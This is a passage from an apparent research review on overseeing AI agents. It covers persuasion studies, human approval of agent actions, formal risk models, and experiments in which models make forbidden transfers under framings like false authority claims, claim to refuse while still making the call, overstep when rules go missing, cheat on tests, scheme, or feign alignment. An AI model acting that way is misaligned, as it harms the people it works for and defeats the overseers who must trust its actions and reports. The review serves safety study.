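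In the opening weeks, 35–40% of visits with clinicians who could see the AI's warnings ended with a red warning still in place. The share was about the same for clinicians without access, for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed each of them how they compared with their colleagues on this measure. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't. In effect, the coaching taught clinicians to agree with the AI more often. This helped because the warnings were mostly sound, but if the AI's advice had been worse, the same coaching would have led clinicians to follow more of its errors.

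Gains in patients' health have been harder to find. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial at Penda with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. The adjusted estimate favoured the AI but was not statistically significant. Diagnoses and treatment plans improved. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 4% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the warnings, partly followed 57.3% and rejected the rest, and the experts considered their choice justified in only 28% of cases. Since so few warnings were bad, most of the unjustified choices must have concerned good advice.

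In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) evaluated the tool's earlier deployment in real clinics. They had physicians examine 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes, though some may have matched what the clinician already planned. Even so, clinicians passed over a lot of the tool's advice, leaving their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters.

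Even deciding which advice was bad proved difficult. Korom and colleagues describe an internal audit of 100 cases from the tool's first version, in which Penda's own team found nothing unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, as in the later evaluation, the chance of a random sample of 100 containing no harmful outputs would be less than one in a thousand. Probably either the reviewers applied different standards or the tool changed between the audit and the evaluation.

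### Advisers that try to persuade

The errors in the medical studies were either accidental or planted by the researchers. None came from an AI with the goal of getting a bad answer accepted, which is what Yudkowsky and Armstrong worried about in the dispute over tool AI. Persuasion experiments are closer to that case, because the AI's task is to change someone's mind.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes, in which the model argued for one side. Across the conditions, opinion moved 9.4 points on average compared with a control group. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

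Selecting replies for their predicted effect on the listener made some models considerably more persuasive. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which replies would change minds, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Across the open models, it also cut the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence reduced accuracy more. With that prompt, a later version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% with other prompts. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make up information was no more convincing.

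A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 conversations to compare AI with skilled people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

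The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. A company could set similar limits on an AI adviser, though the advice would lose some useful detail.

These experiments don't measure how often people accept bad proposals, because a political opinion has no agreed right answer. Participants were also members of the public with little reason to check what they read, whereas an accountant can compare an invoice with a purchase order. The 2026 paper warns that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Testing that would require expert checkers and an AI that chooses the errors they are likely to miss.

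### Approving an agent's actions

When an agent asks before it acts, the person judges actions instead of advice. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions over a day, from morning email to an airport trip and an evening wrap-up. Eleven actions served the day's stated goals, and the other seven were out of scope, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

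Participants had one of three permission settings. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model reviewed the actions, allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that were out of scope. In the third, participants set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

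| Permission setting | People | Prompts per person | Out-of-scope actions stopped | Out-of-scope prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 18 | 142 of 238 (60%) | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| AI model reviews and refers | 44 | 10 | 166 of 308 (54%) | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Person writes rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 97 of 245 (40%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The model reviewer detected every out-of-scope action, but people then approved nearly half of them. A company will gain little from a better detector if the person who makes the final decision usually approves the actions anyway.

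The people who wrote rules stopped the fewest out-of-scope actions, although the difference from the model-review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they rarely decided anything in advance. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead, they had personally approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped two out-of-scope actions without blocking anything the day's tasks required, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Yan can't explain why this group approved actions so readily when asked. Too many prompts is an unlikely explanation, since the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

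Approving an out-of-scope action is sometimes reasonable. At least 84% of each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Between 21% and 48% agreed to a public post saying they were away, which is harder to defend. Participants had no money or privacy of their own at stake, and people might guard their own bank accounts more closely. The average session also took only about 11 minutes, and people might grow careless after hundreds of harmless requests.

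Yan also scripted every request in plain language and included the amount, recipient or data involved. An agent that writes its own requests can get approval by leaving out the detail that would make its user refuse.

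## Formal models of steps, access, copies and irreversible acts

People who review an agent's actions miss some of the bad ones, so the risk depends on how many actions the agent takes, what they can affect and whether anyone can undo them. Researchers use formal models to represent these features as variables and calculate how the risk changes with them. The results follow from the models' assumptions, and measurements are needed to check whether real agents fit those assumptions.

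### Chains of steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, regardless of how earlier steps went, and one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is p^n. If p is 0.999, the agent has a 99% chance of completing 10 steps, a 90% chance of completing 100, and a 37% chance of completing 1,000.

Solving for n gives the longest task the agent can complete at a chosen success rate q: n = ln q / ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that tiny gains in step reliability, p, allow much longer tasks. At a 50% success rate, an agent with p = 0.999 can manage 693 steps, and one with p = 0.9999 can manage 6,931. If the job needs 99% success, the first agent can manage only 10 steps.

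Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same idea to METR's time-horizon data. Ord assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/H), where H is its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

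Requiring a higher success rate q shortens the horizon to the half-life multiplied by ln q / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. METR estimated a half-life of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025. The formula gives it a horizon of 19 minutes at 80% success and less than one minute at 99%. Newer models have far longer horizons, but the ratios are the same for any half-life.

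The real drop in time horizon from 50% to 80% success seems to be steeper than a constant hazard predicts. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

But failing a task is often harmless. An agent that gives up on an invoice, for example, hasn't moved any money. To estimate how much trust a job demands, a model has to separate harmless failures from out-of-scope effects.

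### Attempts and access

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes a run as a series of at most K attempts. Each attempt either lets the run continue or ends it in one of several ways, and the first ending to occur rules out the others. In the simplest version, the chance of each ending stays the same from one attempt to the next.

| Symbol | Chance at each attempt, if the run has not already ended | In paying suppliers |
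|---|---|---|
| s | The agent completes the task within its limits | It pays the last invoice correctly |
| g | The agent stops safely | It reports that it can't match an invoice |
| d | A monitor stops the run | The bank's fraud check freezes the session |
| e | The agent causes an out-of-scope effect | It pays an account that nobody authorised |
| h | The run ends in any of these ways, so h = s + g + d + e | |

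The hazard of an out-of-scope effect is e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope and b is the chance that its environment lets the attempt succeed. If an agent has a 2% chance of trying to pay an unauthorised account and the bank lets half of those payments through, e is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Halving either number halves the hazard, so a company can make up for a less trustworthy agent by restricting its access. Bouke cautions that a and b are not fully independent, because an agent's tools affect what it tries and some attempts are more likely to succeed than others.

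For an out-of-scope effect to happen at attempt t, the run must first survive t − 1 attempts, each with probability 1 − h. The chance of an effect at exactly that attempt is therefore e × (1 − h)^(t − 1). Adding this up over all K attempts gives a geometric series, whose sum is the cumulative chance F:

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

As K grows, (1 − h)^K shrinks towards zero and F approaches e/h, the share of all endings that are out-of-scope effects.

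Bouke compares two agents that never stop safely and have no monitor. On each attempt, the two possible endings are equally likely, with e = s = 0.01 for the first agent and e = s = 0.10 for the second. Both agents therefore have a 50% chance of causing an out-of-scope effect if given unlimited attempts. Within ten attempts, the chance is 0.091 for the first agent (Bouke prints 0.092) and 0.446 for the second, whose runs end much sooner. A ten-attempt test would therefore greatly understate the risk of leaving the first agent running.

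Safe stopping lowers the long-run risk even if the agent is just as inclined to overstep. If the first agent also stops safely at 8% of attempts, h rises from 0.02 to 0.10 and the limit falls from 50% to 10%. Impossible tasks raise the risk. If the agent can't complete the task, s is zero, and if it also never stops and has no monitor, the run can end only in an out-of-scope effect, so the limit is 100% however small e is. At least six of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit involved tasks that agents couldn't complete within their limits.

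The formula also gives the largest budget that keeps F within a tolerance ε (epsilon):

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

If ε is at least e/h, any budget is acceptable. With a tolerance of 5%, the agent with e = s = 0.01 may make up to five attempts, while the agent with e = s = 0.10 may not make any, since its first attempt carries a 10% risk.

### Copies

Suppose a company runs N copies of an agent, and each has a chance F of causing an out-of-scope effect during its run. If the copies are independent, the chance that none causes such an effect is (1 − F)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − F)^N. With F = 0.01 and N = 100, that chance is about 63%.

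Copies of one model share any flaws and often the same instructions and tools, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Bouke notes that without independence, the chance of at least one effect can lie anywhere between F and the smaller of 1 and N × F, which in this example is 1% to 100%. The chance is lowest if all the copies fail in the same circumstances, and highest if no two ever fail together.

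The table compares 100 independent copies with 100 that share a single flaw, which has a 1% chance of making all of them fail. With the shared flaw, it is less likely that at least one copy fails, but there is a chance that all of them fail at once.

| | Independent copies | Copies with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of effects | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 1% |
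| Chance of all 100 | Practically zero | 1% |

If each effect costs $99,000, the average loss is the same whether the copies fail independently or share a flaw. With independent copies, the company will probably lose $99,000 or a small multiple of it, and the first loss serves as a warning. With a shared flaw, it will probably lose nothing, but it has a 1% chance of losing $9.9 million with no warning.

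The available measurements suggest that a second copy of a model is a weak check on the first, because their failures are strongly correlated. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two instances of the same model failed together on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Pairs of models from different vendors also tended to fail together.

When copies can communicate, one that finds a gap in its permissions can tell the rest. Bouke points out that sharing this information could change the chances of completing, stopping and overstepping, so a formula that treats those chances as fixed may be wrong for agents that communicate.

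### How errors in values accumulate

Many errors in an AI's values never cause a distinct effect outside the scope of its task. A purchasing agent that gives slightly too much weight to speed might pay a little extra on every order without ever exceeding its authority. The total harm depends on how the errors combine.

Suppose the agent places 10,000 orders. If each price is randomly $10 too high or too low, most of the errors cancel. The typical total error grows with the square root of the number of orders, so it is about $10 × √10,000 = $1,000. If the agent instead overpays by $1 on every order, the company loses $10,000, ten times as much.

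Errors can grow faster still if each one influences the next, for example if the agent uses the last price it paid as the starting point for its next negotiation. *SJEPA* (2026), a paper on predicting how systems change over time, gives a bound for errors of this kind. Let δ (delta) be the largest new error at each step and L the largest factor by which a step can multiply existing errors. Starting from no error, the total after n steps is at most:

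δ × (L^n − 1) / (L − 1), or δ × n if L = 1

With a new error of $1 at each of 100 steps, the bound is $10 if L is 0.9, $100 if L is 1, and about $2,610 if L is 1.05. Even slight feedback therefore matters a lot over a long run. Regular corrections that shrink old errors, such as checking prices against the market, keep the total small.

Feedback matters most in machines that move. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems that learn by copying an expert. When such a system picks from separate options, such as words or chess moves, its errors grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps. In continuous control, such as steering, they can grow exponentially, even if the machine tends to settle after a disturbance. The proof covers fairly simple controllers and does not always apply to more complex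 ones. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that, in practice, compounding errors had a large effect when a system had learned from only 100 demonstrations, but a fairly modest one with 200 to 1,000.

*The Hot Mess of AI* gave models the same tasks many times and found that the longer they reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (random error) rather than bias (systematic error). Averaging the answers of m independent runs divides the variance by m and leaves the bias unchanged. Combining several answers did reduce the random share in the paper's tests.

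This is encouraging for work where errors can offset each other, such as estimating prices. It helps much less with irreversible actions, because an agent that deletes the wrong database in one run can't make up for it by being too cautious in the next.

### The value of waiting

Economists worked out the case for caution about irreversible decisions in two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry examined whether to destroy public forest to build a ring road around Paris, and proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

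Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model with two periods. The decision-maker can commit now or wait, and a commitment can't be undone. Let θ (theta) stand for whatever is still unknown, B(1, θ) for the second-period benefit if the commitment is in place, and B(0, θ) for the benefit if it isn't. E means the average over the possible values of θ. The option value is:

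E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

The first term is the average benefit of choosing after learning θ, and the second is the benefit of choosing beforehand. The difference can't be negative, because someone who knows θ can always make the same choice as before and will sometimes make a better one.

Suppose a purchasing agent is considering a contract that it can't cancel. The contract has a 60% chance of saving the company $100,000 and a 40% chance of costing it $80,000. Its average value is $28,000, so an agent that considers only averages would sign. If a month's trial would reveal the outcome, the company could wait and sign only in the good case. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × $100,000 = $60,000 on average, before counting the cost of the delay. The option value is the difference, $60,000 − $28,000 = $32,000, and the company should wait unless the delay would cost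 more than that.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* emphasises that waiting has this extra value only if the decision is irreversible, its benefits are uncertain and the decision-maker can learn more in the meantime. Making an agent pause before an irreversible action is therefore useful if someone investigates during the pause. If a clerk merely clicks "approve" the next morning, the company has delayed the action without learning anything.

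Waiting can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where acting late may allow permanent damage, though acting early may waste money. A purchasing agent faces the same problem if delaying an order during a shortage would permanently lose an important customer. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift benefits between periods.

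### Low-stakes jobs

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if people care only about the system's average behaviour over a long period, and very little about any small number of decisions. In such a job, developers can let the system make mistakes, collect the results and retrain it. They don't need to foresee every unusual case, because the system will adapt before its errors do lasting harm.

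Christiano also states the condition formally. Let ρ (rho) be the most that one decision can change the total value of the outcome, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take account of an error, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system to fall short of a perfectly aligned one by no more than a constant multiple of:

ρ × k × √T

Because the total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the average per decision shrinks over time. Suppose one bad payment proposal costs $250 in rework and retraining takes account of errors after 40 decisions. Ignoring the constant, the total shortfall is $1 million over 10,000 decisions, or $100 each, and $10 million over a million decisions, or $10 each. The damage possible before retraining takes effect, ρ × k, is only $10,000. If each bad decision could cost $99,000, that damage would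 be almost $4 million, and the company might not last long enough to benefit from the improvement.

Longer unsupervised runs and extra copies both raise k. A hundred copies make a hundred times as many decisions before the next retraining, so a job that is low-stakes for one agent may not be low-stakes for a hundred.

The argument has limits even for low-stakes jobs. The mathematical guarantee applies to learning problems with convex losses, which are simpler than those neural networks present, and Christiano extends it to neural networks only by informal argument. Retraining needs a good measure of what people want. Without one, Christiano warns, things could get worse through many small changes that nobody understands. The definition of low stakes also excludes any system that could quickly corrupt its own training or take resources from people.

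### The three payment jobs compared

Bouke's model can compare the three versions of the supplier-payment job, here with illustrative inputs. The same agent does all three and attempts something out of scope on one step in a thousand, so a = 0.001. Each run has a fixed length, and for simplicity only an out-of-scope effect can end it early. So h equals e, and the formula becomes F = 1 − (1 − ab)^K.

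| Job | Steps (K) | Chance an attempt succeeds (b) | Chance of an effect (F) | Highest a that keeps F at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory: a clerk checks each proposed payment | 40 | 0.1 | 0.4% | 1 in 400 |
| Bounded: the agent corrects a copy of the ledger | 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 1 in 200 |
| Open-world: the agent runs purchasing for a quarter | 5,000 | 0.5 | 92% | 1 in 250,000 |

The last column is a rough measure of the trust each job demands. For the open-world job, the company must be confident that the agent's rate of overstepping is about 600 times lower than the rate the advisory job allows. The bounded job involves 50 times as many steps as the advisory one but demands slightly less trust, because almost nothing the agent does in the copy can affect anything outside it. If someone set the copy to overwrite the real ledger automatically, b would rise to nearly 1 and F to about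 86%.

These results are sensitive to the inputs. If the clerk missed bad proposals as often as the dermatologists deferred to CORA's wrong answers (17 times in 48), the advisory job would require an agent that oversteps on at most 1 step in 1,400.

When the risk is small, the chance of at least one effect is roughly N × K × a × b. The chance is never higher than this product, even if the copies' failures are related. If the number of copies, steps or successful attempts rises tenfold, the agent must overstep a tenth as often to keep the chance the same. Reversibility affects how large a chance the company will accept. If a mistake in the open-world job would do 100 times as much lasting harm, the company might accept only a 0.01% chance of it, and the agent could then overstep on no more than about 1 step in 25 million.

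### Objections

These models may be too pessimistic about long runs, because agents often notice and fix their own mistakes. If an agent that errs at one step in a thousand fixes 90% of its errors in time, its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe a system that solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. The system gave each move to a separate language-model agent and repeated the request until one answer led every other by three votes.

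Suppose each vote is right with probability p, all the wrong votes agree, and an answer wins once it leads by m votes. The correct answer then wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m). If 1% of votes are wrong, requiring a lead of three gives a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle, and a lead of four gives 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks become practical.

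Voting works only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues discarded overlong and badly formatted answers, partly because such answers made two wrong votes on the same move more likely. The puzzle also has one right answer at each step, and the agents received the strategy in advance. If every copy values speed over its employer's money, they will all vote for the wrong payment. Voting therefore reduces mistakes of skill much more than mistakes caused by bad values, and it can't recover money already paid.

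Errors can also lead to more errors. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers, its later answers became less accurate. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this.

A second objection is that hazards are not constant. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve has a shape parameter, c, which equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is lower if the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's fit put c at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A falling hazard shortens the high-reliability horizons relative to the 50% horizon, because more of the failures come early. With c = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 with a constant hazard. But another curve that fits the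 data slightly better gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's, so Ord considers these horizons deeply uncertain.

The hazard may only appear to fall during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that differences between tasks can produce the same curve. In a set of 100 tasks, for example, half might have a 10% chance of failure at each step and half a 50% chance. At the first step, 30% fail. The hard tasks drop out sooner, so 24% of the remaining tasks fail at the second step and 19% at the third, even though each task's chance of failure never changes. Repeated runs suggest that tasks differ greatly. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

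Bouke's model can handle changing hazards by adding up the risk with a different e and h for each attempt. But if the hazards change, a safe budget calculated from short runs may be wrong for long ones. In Zhao's experiments, two open models did worse on the same opening steps when the whole task was longer.

The hardest objection to answer is that a system with bad aims could behave well until a decisive action becomes available. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls outwardly cooperative behaviour that hides misalignment "pseudo-alignment". Suppose a company puts the chance that its agent has bad aims at 5%. If an agent with bad aims would misbehave in 1% of runs, 300 clean runs reduce the estimate to about 0.3%. If it would instead behave well until it had access to the main bank account, its record until then would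 be as clean as a good agent's, and the estimate should stay at 5%.

Even for an agent that isn't waiting, a clean record has to be very long. Ruling out an overstepping rate of *a* with 95% confidence takes about 3/*a* clean steps. For the open-world payment job, that is 750,000 steps, or 150 quarters of purchasing. The record must also include blocked attempts, because if the environment blocks everything, *b* is zero and the absence of out-of-scope effects is no evidence about *a*.

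*The Hot Mess of AI* offers a partial reply, since an agent that becomes more erratic over long runs may struggle to carry out a patient plan. But the paper measured errors on ordinary tests, not hidden aims, and later models may be more consistent. A more dependable response is to deny the agent the access it would need to take the decisive action. If it can never move more than $1,000 a day, even an agent that waits for the right moment can take only $1,000 before the next daily check, provided the limit holds and someone makes the check.

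## Experiments that change what an agent can touch

Keeping an agent away from the main bank account lowers the chance that an out-of-scope attempt succeeds, which is b in the formula e = a × b. It might also change a, the chance that the agent makes the attempt. Experiments that give a model the same task with different tools have studied both effects, and they come closest to isolating the effect of affordances.

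### Money transfers with and without tools

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested how two open models, Llama 3.1 and the smaller Mistral 7B, handled transfers at a simulated bank. The bank's policy limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade working around the limit. Each task had three versions. In the first, the model could only write a reply. In the second, it had a transfer tool, and the bank recorded forbidden transfers but let them through. In the third, it had the tool, but the bank blocked forbidden transfers. The table gives the share of runs with the tool in which each model made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

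| Type of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Calls the transfer an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, the rate of forbidden transfers was 0%, because a model that can only write can't move money. The paper calls the measure "not applicable by design" in that setting. A fairer comparison is between what the models did with the tool and what they wrote without it. Llama's replies never broke the policy, so it behaved much worse with the tool than its replies suggested. Mistral's replies broke the policy in up to 18% of runs, depending on the type of request. For emergencies, its rate was 18% both with and without the tool.

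When requests required arithmetic, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of the runs where the bank blocked them and completed them in 41% of the runs where the bank let them through. These are separate runs, and the bank blocked nothing in the second set, so the gap doesn't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the bank's controls stopped nearly half of the unsafe attempts. For the same reason, dividing one figure by the other doesn't give b, which was zero by design when the bank blocked transfers. The results don't explain why the rates differ, but they do show that a company checking only its account balance would have missed the attempts that the bank blocked.

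### Requests that models refuse in chat

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used a more informative baseline, because their models could refuse both with and without tools. They wrote matched chat and tool-use versions of 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Five open models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests in chat. When given tools, the models made unsafe tool calls on between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. Adding safety reminders to the instructions cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for Alibaba's Qwen3.

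The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the models that differs between harmful and harmless requests, and treated its strength as a refusal signal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal to its chat level removed 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in the fifth, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all.

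Having tools therefore seems to change how a model processes a request, although this one signal explains only part of the change. The versions with tools also told the model which tools to use, so some of the effect may come from that wording and not from the tools.

A model can also decline a request in its written reply while making the forbidden tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models from several developers, and each sometimes did this. It happened 219 times even when the instructions stressed safety. Someone who read only the model's messages in these cases would have thought it had behaved well.

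Cartagena and Teixeira then added software that blocked forbidden calls. Less private information leaked, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. The restriction lowered b and left a roughly unchanged.

### A missing rule and an available action

Agents also need to know where their authority ends. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied whether an agent could still see the rules limiting its authority and whether its simulated environment offered a forbidden action that would work. Five models did six kinds of job, such as sorting email and moving data. Each job was legitimate, and the agent could always end it properly without breaking a rule. The table shows how often the agent caused an unauthorised effect, with 300 runs in each cell.

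| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules visible | 0% | 9.33% |
| Rules removed | 0% | 55% |

Both zeros are again true by construction, because the study counts effects rather than attempts, and an agent can't cause a forbidden effect if none of its available actions would produce one. The informative comparison is between the cases where the action was available, in which visible rules lowered the rate from 55% to 9.33%. Time pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the action was available and the rules were missing.

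The 9.33% is 28 runs, and the paper's breakdown by job implies that all 28 came from one job, recovering a missing file. The rules for that job told the agent to report that it was blocked if the documented checks failed. Fifty agents could see this instruction and had a forbidden alternative, and more than half of them took the alternative. In the other five jobs, no agent broke a rule it could see.

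Ying and colleagues next tried ten new kinds of job, all with time pressure, missing rules and a forbidden action the agent could take. Agents overstepped in 62% of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30% to 92% across models and from 20% to 100% across jobs. When the researchers put the rules back and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 0% in another 250 runs, even though the forbidden action still worked.

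A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long job the software around it replaces older messages with a summary. Rules can go missing this way in ordinary use. In four of the ten jobs, agents overstepped in 87% of runs when the summary left out the rules and in none when it kept them. But the researchers chose what each summary left out.

In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), models wrote the summaries. Across seven models and nine tasks, no agent broke a rule while the full history was visible, but 30% did after a single round of summarising. The rate was 0% for the best model and 59% for the two worst. In 81 summarised runs that were checked more closely, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke the rule 40% of the time when the summary had dropped it. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as the word limit for summaries fell from 300 to 15. Repeating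 the rule word for word after each summary brought violations back to zero.

Chen also ran agents that had never received the rule, and they took the forbidden action 47% of the time. Many of these actions, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer, would be normal at another company. The 55% in *The Missing Boundary* may come mostly from agents that didn't know a rule rather than agents willing to break one. If so, a company could fix much of the problem by keeping the rules in the agent's context, without improving the model's values. If it can't be sure they will stay there, it can remove the agent's access instead.

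### When the permitted route runs out

The agents looking for the missing file broke a visible rule when the approved method failed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created this situation deliberately by giving agents programming tasks in which the automatic tests contradicted the written instructions. The agents were told to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed the tests must have cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks in one set.

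The researchers then let agents flag a faulty task to a person, which ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option reduced cheating much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The extra option made the OpenAI models overstep less often because it gave them an acceptable way to stop. In the terms of Bouke's model of competing endings, it raised the chance of a safe stop.

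Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests preserved ordinary performance and prevented one common way of cheating, but not the others. On larger software projects, agents with a fuller set of tools generally cheated more than agents with a minimal set.

Removing a single tool can greatly reduce scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues aims its principals don't share. Elstner reports a case in testing where this cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 7%. More oversight sometimes made scheming more common, so restrictions on an agent don't always have the effect their designers expect.

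Agents may also use more access than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues offered 11 models six tools for each of 544 tasks. Any of the six could do the job, but three had wider powers than necessary. Six models used one of the more powerful tools in over 30% of tasks, although the best models stayed below 10%. Temporary errors made this worse. GPT-5.2 began with an unnecessarily powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one after trying one weaker tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. The agents were allowed to use all six tools, so these choices weren't out of scope, but each one increased the harm a mistake could do.

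*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) keeps the models' access constant and changes what they are permitted to do. It gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks on simulated websites, where the only way to reach the goal was to go beyond the limits a client might set. Without limits, the models reached the goal in 12% to 81% of runs. When limits were set, the models stayed within them in 34% to 87% of runs.

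More capable models weren't consistently better or worse at respecting the limits. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the goal 10 percentage points more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it was allowed to, but it also stayed within the limits more often (70% against 34%). The model that stayed within the limits most often (87%) was one of the two least capable, and this may be partly because it couldn't find a way past them.

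Most of the violations did not show in the agent's answer. Of the 558 the researchers counted, 227 were certain because the agent submitted an answer it could only have got by breaking the limits. An AI judge found the other 331 by reading the records of what the agents did. In a human check, the judge missed no violations but flagged some runs that had none, so the true total is probably somewhat lower.

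### Agents with more access than authority

Most real tasks have a permitted solution. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues, mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and built 286 simulated tasks from them. Agents could take either permitted or forbidden routes in these tasks. In one task, the agent was allowed to read a forum for help with a programming error but not to post from the user's account.

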